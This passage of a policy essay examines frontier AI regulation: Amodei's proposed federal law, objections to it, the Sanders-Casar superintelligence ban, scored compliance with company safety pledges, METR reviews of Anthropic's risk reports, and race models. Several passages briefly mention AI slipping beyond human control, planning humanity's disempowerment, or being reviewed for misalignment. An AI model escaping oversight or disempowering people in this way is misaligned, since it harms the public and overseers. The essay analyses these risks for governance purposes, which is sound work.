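Anthropic had already asked Congress in June for mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), its proposal would apply above 10²⁵ calculations, the European threshold, to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and sets out five principles for a federal law:

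1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined procedure.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee, and check that its safeguards are adequate and work as described.
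4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These principles would fill the largest gaps in the state laws. An evaluator inside the company could have seen the researcher's failed test, and officials could have stopped the release. The plan also covers training and internal use, so it would apply to models that do damage before release. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on. He also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

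Amodei runs a company that the law would govern, so critics may see the plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Some critics, though, think the plan should go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the assessments, tests, embedded evaluators and power to block models, but expects disputes over the use of that power because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

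### The risk of legislating too early

Rules written now may turn out to be wrong, and a legislature is unlikely to revise them as often as Anthropic has revised its own policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on how to put SB 53 into practice, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too soon, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

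Their answer is to begin with laws that produce evidence. A duty to publish a framework or report an incident is useful even if legislators have misjudged which dangers matter, since the reports will help them find out. John Bailey similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. He wrote *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions, although only the legislature can change them.

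The answer works well for disclosure. It works less well for a power to block models, because officials need some standard for what is too dangerous, and they may get it wrong. It also depends on the government getting the right information. Singer and colleagues say California still has to ensure this for serious incidents, and the narrow definition in SB 53 suggests they are right. They also warn that AI may come to automate AI research entirely, which could leave legislators very little time to act on the evidence they receive.

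## Objections that frameworks do harm or do too little

Some critics of Amodei's plan for a federal law thought it would let a few large companies dominate the industry, and others thought no such law could make frontier AI acceptable. A longer-standing group of critics, mostly academics, complains that companies adopt ethical frameworks to prevent legislation. Each objection depends on a factual claim that readers can test.

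### Rules that only large companies can afford

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if a lab sells a single family of models. If assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and a company with $500 million would spend 4%. A start-up with $10 million could not comply. Sacks worries most about the many small custom models that businesses now make for their own use.

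The charge can hold even if Amodei believes in the plan, because he may still have designed rules that suit a company with Anthropic's staff and budget. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone also tends to keep the leader in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slower pace, although Karpf thinks an unregulated race would be worse.

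One objection to a law is that it could cover too many companies. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him conceding that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, which he expected would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. But Anthropic's June proposal also set a minimum for revenue or research spending, which a small start-up would not reach. His objection is much weaker against a law that also considers a company's size than against one that counts only computing power, where it is strong.

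Custom models are harder to classify. A firm that adapts a large model for its own use does little training itself, so legislators have to decide whether to count the computing power used to train the original. If they do, thousands of ordinary businesses could legally count as owning a frontier model, and only the test of size would exempt most of them.

California's SB 53 so far gives little support to the claim that the costs will fall on companies too small to bear them, because most of its duties apply to large developers. The cost of outside audits is still unknown, since the first state law to require them does not do so until 2028.

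VandeHei and Allen also report the safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their guardrails. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it makes the problem of capture worse, because a law that reaches all the dangerous models would have to cover small developers and impose on them the costs that Sacks describes.

Rules can also delay useful work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On that view, even a short delay leads to deaths. Amodei still wants to slow down, because he considers building too fast reckless and thinks progress will seem fast anyway.

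Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a three-month delay led to a million deaths that new medicines would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Sacks presumably thinks the risk is too small for this calculation to matter, since he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

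### Open models as a check on power

Mistral, a French developer that publishes its model weights, objects to leaving safety to a few large companies. In July 2026 it received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and replied that the index penalised open models. In its statement, quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that its business customers can adapt its models and build in the safety controls their work requires. It saw a risk in a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and called open, independently examined models "the check on that concentration of power".

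Mistral has identified a weakness in most company-written frameworks, which depend on a developer's own account of a model that outsiders can use only on the developer's terms. Anyone with suitable hardware can test an open model, including researchers whom OpenAI or Anthropic would not invite. They can also keep a copy, so the developer cannot quietly change the model after they criticise it.

Testing a model does not amount to understanding it, because nobody can read its weights as a programmer reads ordinary code. If a tester finds a dangerous fault, the developer cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Criminals can also adapt the model. People can learn little from the weights about how the company trained the model or what its own tests found. Mistral did not answer the index's survey, though five of the nine companies did.

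Mistral is right only if outsiders find the serious faults in open models and users protect themselves before somebody exploits those faults. That is plausible for bias, because many users have a reason to look for it and it does its damage gradually. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because one malicious user could be enough to cause the harm.

### Ethics as a shield against regulation

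Sacks proposes that companies take responsibility themselves instead of being regulated by law, and he praised the White House Accord because its signers were doing so. According to Basu, the Accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Critics of ethics washing had warned for years that voluntary promises would replace laws in this way.

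Ben Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, argued that companies and governments often turn to ethics because it is the easy option. A company can choose from many competing sets of principles, adopt one that suits it and then present the choice as a reason why legislators need not act. Wagner worried especially about rights that people already have. A company that lists privacy among its values can weigh it against profit, whereas someone with a legal right to privacy can sue. To separate serious commitments from decoration, Wagner proposed that a company should:

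1. involve the people affected, early and regularly;
2. accept independent oversight from outside;
3. make its decisions openly and explain them;
4. keep a stable list of standards and justify why it chose them over others;
5. make sure that ethics does not replace fundamental rights;
6. state how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens if the two conflict.

The Accord would do badly on this list. Its outside auditors partly meet the second item, but the text does not require companies to explain their decisions or consult the people a model might harm.

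Thilo Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 sets of guidelines and found that accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about 80% of them. Hagendorff pointed out that engineers can look for technical solutions to such problems. The guidelines said much less about AI's energy use or the badly paid people who label its training data, which are harder to fix with better software. Hagendorff also argued that industry guidelines suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough, although a company that ignores its own guidelines usually suffers no penalty.

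Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts much of this criticism. One of her examples is an AI advisory council that Google announced in 2019 and dissolved about a week later. But Bietti also warns against the opposite mistake, which she calls ethics bashing. People who have seen companies misuse ethics may conclude that ethics consists of advisory boards and corporate codes, and dismiss all of it. They may also treat moral philosophy as a rival to political action, or as an academic pastime with no practical use.

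Bietti replies that moral philosophy helps people work out what is worth protecting and why. People who want binding law need it too, because a legislature that bans "unreasonable" risk still has to decide which risks are unreasonable. Critics who complain about ethics washing are also making a moral argument, since they are accusing companies of a kind of dishonesty. Her argument is persuasive as a defense of ethical reasoning, but it does little to support the corporate codes.

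The ethics-washing argument requires both that companies break their promises and that stronger laws would have passed, or passed sooner, if companies had promised nothing. The second claim is hard to establish because nobody can observe what Washington would have done without the Accord. The available evidence is mixed. Congress has passed no comparable statute since the first White House pledge in 2023, as critics would expect, but legislators in California and the EU took the safety frameworks that companies had invented and made them compulsory.

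The argument fits a company that praises ethics in public and lobbies against every bill, but it does not easily fit Amodei. He is asking Congress to create a power that could block his own company's models, and he says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that he publicly fought the 2025 attempt to override state laws without passing a federal one. A critic can accuse Anthropic of keeping regulation away or of using it against smaller rivals, but cannot easily make both charges about the same bill.

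### The statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company"

More than 1,000 people have signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety promises and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers say that Anthropic warns of recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

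The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organised the statement, accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The second charge is a matter of record. Basu's account of a leaked prospectus gives the first some support, because Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies must disclose risks to investors, so warnings in a prospectus are normal, but very few mention risks to humanity's survival.

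The list of signers shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it does not show that they agree on what should happen instead. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wants development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", so a signature does not imply support for a ban.

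The signers who do want to stop can argue more generally that if even the company that presents itself as the careful one gave up its promise to pause, a better-written framework may not solve the problem. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's hope of leading a "race to the top". He argues that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safeguards, and that the safeguards don't make up for the speed because even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate".

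Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. That narrows the disagreement a good deal, because the people calling for a ban mostly doubt that point.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

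Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that reflects those doubts and would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, can easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

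The bill treats other advanced AI less severely. Development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and obtain approval before release, so for these systems the bill is a strict framework. Superintelligence is the only kind of AI for which the bill treats every possible safeguard as inadequate. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, officials would have to find an unacceptable risk before they could block a model.

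Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. Some of their employees agree, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (quoted in Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

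Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw models already in use. It also bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the bill would make frontier models illegal immediately. Its criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. Schlangen notes that the original bill uses that term only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need new drafting.

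Some people who fear AI also oppose the ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the November statement, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he called a permanent ban by one country too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He would accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and wants a federal AI agency. He prefers a standard proposed by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, under which companies could build more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority "with high assurance" that they could control those systems. This standard might stop development for as long as a ban would, but it would give companies a reason to work on control.

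The case for a permanent ban depends on the claim that nobody will learn to control superintelligence. No experiment can safely settle that in advance, though people can track whether control of existing models improves as fast as their abilities do. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, concede part of the claim in a memo quoted by VandeHei and Allen, writing that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". They propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and would have companies prove their safeguards before each new threshold. This is closer to Aguirre's standard than to a ban.

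A ban would also have to be enforced in other countries, or it would mainly change who builds superintelligence and when. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, and Sanders has urged President Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. The week Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

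## Do companies keep their commitments?

Supporters of voluntary pledges assume companies will mostly keep them, while critics of ethics washing assume they won't. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but mainly using documents the companies chose to publish.

### The White House commitments, scored

Researchers have examined the 2023 White House commitments more closely than any others. Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. They scored each of the 16 companies that had signed on all 30, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it was doing what the indicator required. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024 and did not use leaks or news reports. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company by its flagship model.

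Two researchers scored every indicator separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 yes-or-no scores, almost a quarter, which the whole team then discussed. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the pledge. For instance, the companies had promised to protect children without specifying what that involved. Meta earned the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes it impossible to detect child sexual exploitation there.

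The indicator on insider threats shows how a promise became a score. The pledge commits each company to a "robust insider threat detection program", with protection comparable to what it gives its most valuable trade secrets. To earn the point, a company only had to run such a program for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk program. The researchers found no evidence of one at OpenAI. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection but got no point because nothing clearly indicated that it used the service to protect its own AI. Palantir got the point automatically because it did not appear to train frontier models.

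Of the 16 companies, therefore, only Anthropic really passed, and the evidence was a sentence in a policy document. Outsiders could not judge from that sentence whether the program was robust or would catch anyone.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of origin | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
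| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cutoff. The average was 53% in one version of the paper and 52% in the abstract Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. The figure for model weights is 17% if Palantir scores zero and 23% if Palantir gets full marks because it has no frontier model to protect.

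The score for watermarks is inflated because companies whose models don't produce audio or images got full marks for labelling them. But the eight companies whose models do produce audio or images averaged 84%, still the best result on any commitment.

### What the scores leave out

The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and score zero on them. Such a zero means outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that describing security in full might help a thief. But at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

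Companies showed much the same gaps when they had the chance to describe their private efforts, so a lack of public disclosure doesn't explain all the low scores. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked the seven original signers how they had carried out the commitments, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reports and help for outsiders who find flaws.

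The scoring was also generous in places. The researchers credited a company for a constructive step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere, and most indicators measured only whether a practice existed, not how good it was. OpenAI's 83% therefore doesn't mean it did 83% of what the White House intended. Some companies graded themselves even more generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information about risks by publishing material on its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. They still gave Meta the point because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members exchange such information.

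The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cutoff, and the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. Measuring the pledge's effect would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future pledges report after six months on what they did about each promise, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed.

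### Seoul frameworks, late system cards and transparency

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because the signers promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Most of the largest developers now have one. But twenty companies signed, and METR's comparison of published frameworks covers twelve developers, so it omits at least eight signers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had no published framework. The institute had stopped collecting evidence in June, about 16 months after the deadline. It also urged Mistral, another signer, to publish a full framework.

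xAI did publish one. The institute's reviewers found, however, that no procedure connected a breach of its thresholds to decisions about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI therefore produced the document without the binding limit that the Seoul signers had promised.

Companies have also published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. This was a reasonable defence, since the White House's model-specific commitments covered only models more powerful than existing ones, but OpenAI itself decided which of its models counted.

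Developers may be growing less open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores them on 100 indicators that cover how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers revised the indicators in between, so stricter criteria may explain some of the fall.

### The AI Safety Index

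The Future of Life Institute judges companies against what its reviewers think a responsible developer should do, whether or not the companies promised to do it. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gave the reviewers published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, which partly avoids the problem of silence in the White House study. Cumming (2025) noted in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies answered the questionnaire for the first time in the previous edition.

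| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
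| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers how companies prepare for AI that people might lose control of. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest grade in this category on the scorecard, a D+, though the accompanying text gives only an upper limit of C-. Of the eight companies the institute graded in December 2025, four, including OpenAI, received a lower overall grade in July, and only Meta received a higher one.

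The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, and several reviewers had well-known views before they graded the companies. David Krueger of the University of Montreal started a public statement on the risks of AI and calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers who worried less about losing control of AI would probably have given higher marks, particularly for existential safety. The institute also publishes only averages, so readers can't tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed. The grades are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether a C is good enough.

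The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger points. Some now take competitors' behaviour into account. This finding depends much less on who did the grading, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' documents. Axios took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable alternative.

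Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, goes further. He says that companies once promised to release new systems only with safeguards that matched the systems' abilities, but now plan to release them even if they are demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's delays to Astra that August, after the index appeared, are evidence against such a broad claim.

### What Anthropic reported about its own speed

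Anthropic publishes risk reports and has let METR compare some of them with internal evidence. METR (2026) first reviewed the February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

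Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than a factor of two.

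The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private text added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

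In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. But a reader would have assumed a comfortable margin, while people inside the company could see that there was hardly any. Anthropic had chosen the threshold, made the estimate and decided how much of its doubt to publish. Outsiders learned of that doubt almost three months after the public version appeared, and only because METR had read the private report.

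METR also investigated how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it told them that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

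The outside check also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", and reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full version (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

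METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

Companies have also made some uncomfortable admissions in their own reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Classifiers are among the main safeguards Anthropic had promised against such weapons, so the gap was a lapse in an important commitment, and outsiders would have found it very hard to detect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports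 but came to welcome them because Anthropic revealed a lot that it "did not have to disclose".

Mowshowitz adds the condition that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst, which nobody outside the company can confirm. People know about Anthropic's mistakes partly because it publishes long reports and lets METR read the private versions. A company that does neither, such as xAI, may have made worse mistakes that nobody has found.

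### Which promises companies keep

Companies have been most reliable at keeping promises that also help them sell their products. The 16 companies that signed the White House commitments promised to report both what their models could do and how they had tested them for danger. All of them described their models' capabilities, but only five published tests for severe risks such as biological weapons or harm to children. Customers want to know what a model can do, whereas the results of a safety test might put them off.

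Companies have also met some promises to add safeguards, at least when they could do so without giving up a model. Anthropic built the classifiers its policy required, though there was a gap later, and OpenAI accepted delays to Astra while it strengthened its protections.

Companies have a worse record on promises to give outsiders access. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public safety information with the US government, by giving a federal institute access to their models. Half of the White House signers scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, although a company that offers such rewards has a strong reason to publicize them. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for these failures than for the companies' silence about model weights.

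Companies have been worst at keeping promises to refrain from something profitable. Besides the promises to pause, the Future of Life Institute points to military work as another example. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed course and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic still sets limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

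In most of these cases the company changed the rule instead of openly breaking it. A researcher who compared the company's conduct with the current text might find full compliance, even if the company was doing what the old text had forbidden. The White House study could not have detected this, because that pledge did not change while the researchers scored it. To measure whether companies keep their commitments, researchers also have to save the old versions and record what each revision removed.

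## Does competition undo a company's promises?

Anthropic defended ending its promise to pause by arguing that if one company stops while others carry on, a less careful company may take the lead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies state that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Whether that pressure leads a company to break a promise depends largely on what it would gain by doing so while its rivals keep theirs.

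### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, and each must decide whether to keep its promise without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how well each company does overall, counting its profits and its share of the harm from any disaster.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
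| A keeps its promise | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A breaks its promise | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. A therefore gains 1 by breaking its promise whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both break their promises and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A would break its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own.

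A penalty can solve this problem. Breaking the promise always gains a company 1, so an expected penalty of more than 1 makes keeping it the better choice in every case. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator catches one breach in four, the fine must exceed 4, which is more than a lone breaker gets in total. If the regulator catches half, a fine just above 2 is enough.

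Now suppose that a company that breaks its promise alone gets only 2, perhaps because customers and staff leave. A then does better by keeping its promise if B keeps its own (3 against 2) and by breaking it if B breaks its own (1 against 0), so each company wants to do whatever the other does. If A thinks that B will keep its promise with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from keeping its own and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from breaking it, so it should keep its promise when *p* is above one half. If each company trusts the other that much, both can keep their promises without a fine.

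By "race to the top," Amodei in effect claims that the industry can move from the first game to the second. In his November essay, he describes one way to do this. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates will praise a practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Candidates can also reward only what they can see, such as a published policy, and are unlikely to know if managers ignored a failed test.

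### What the race models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm, and every team loses everything if there is a disaster.

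Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.3. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the team behind will abandon all safety for a chance to win. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If each team instead values a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The team behind could still win by cutting its safety to 0.3, but it would no longer gain by doing so.

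Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. More surprisingly, they found that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Information helps companies trust each other in the second game because it concerns a rival's safeguards, which help a company judge whether it can risk holding back. Learning about a rival's capabilities only shows a company how close the race is. A company that publishes impressive test scores and little about its safeguards may therefore make the race more dangerous.

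*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges in a race between AI companies. Safe development is slower and costs more, while a company that cuts corners risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Reckless companies work *s* times as fast as safe ones, and two reckless companies do better than two safe ones when *s* multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster is more than 1. In the paper's main examples *s* is 1.5, so the companies as a group do better by cutting corners when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, companies choose safety on their own. Between those figures, they would all gain if they all developed safely, but competition drives them to cut corners.

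In the model, pairs of companies can then promise to be safe. A promise counts only if both companies make it. If one breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A company that never promised is free to take risks. In the simulations, companies tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. For much of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to make the promise, keep it if the other company also makes it, punish companies that break it, and cut corners against any that refuse to make it. A company gains little by refusing, because its rival will then cut corners too.

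This result depends on punishment. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some companies make promises and break them. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one remedy, but that requires someone to discover the cheating.

In the model, the reckless company loses its winnings in a disaster but no one outside the race is hurt, so the claim that recklessness is sometimes best for the group applies only to developers. Including harm to other people would shrink the range in which companies should be free to refuse the promise. The model also leaves out real companies' option to rewrite the promise. A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), acknowledges that this line of work allows only fully safe or fully unsafe conduct.

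### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3 on February 24, 2026. The old policy described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that version 3 removes this language, and with it the implied promise to pause.

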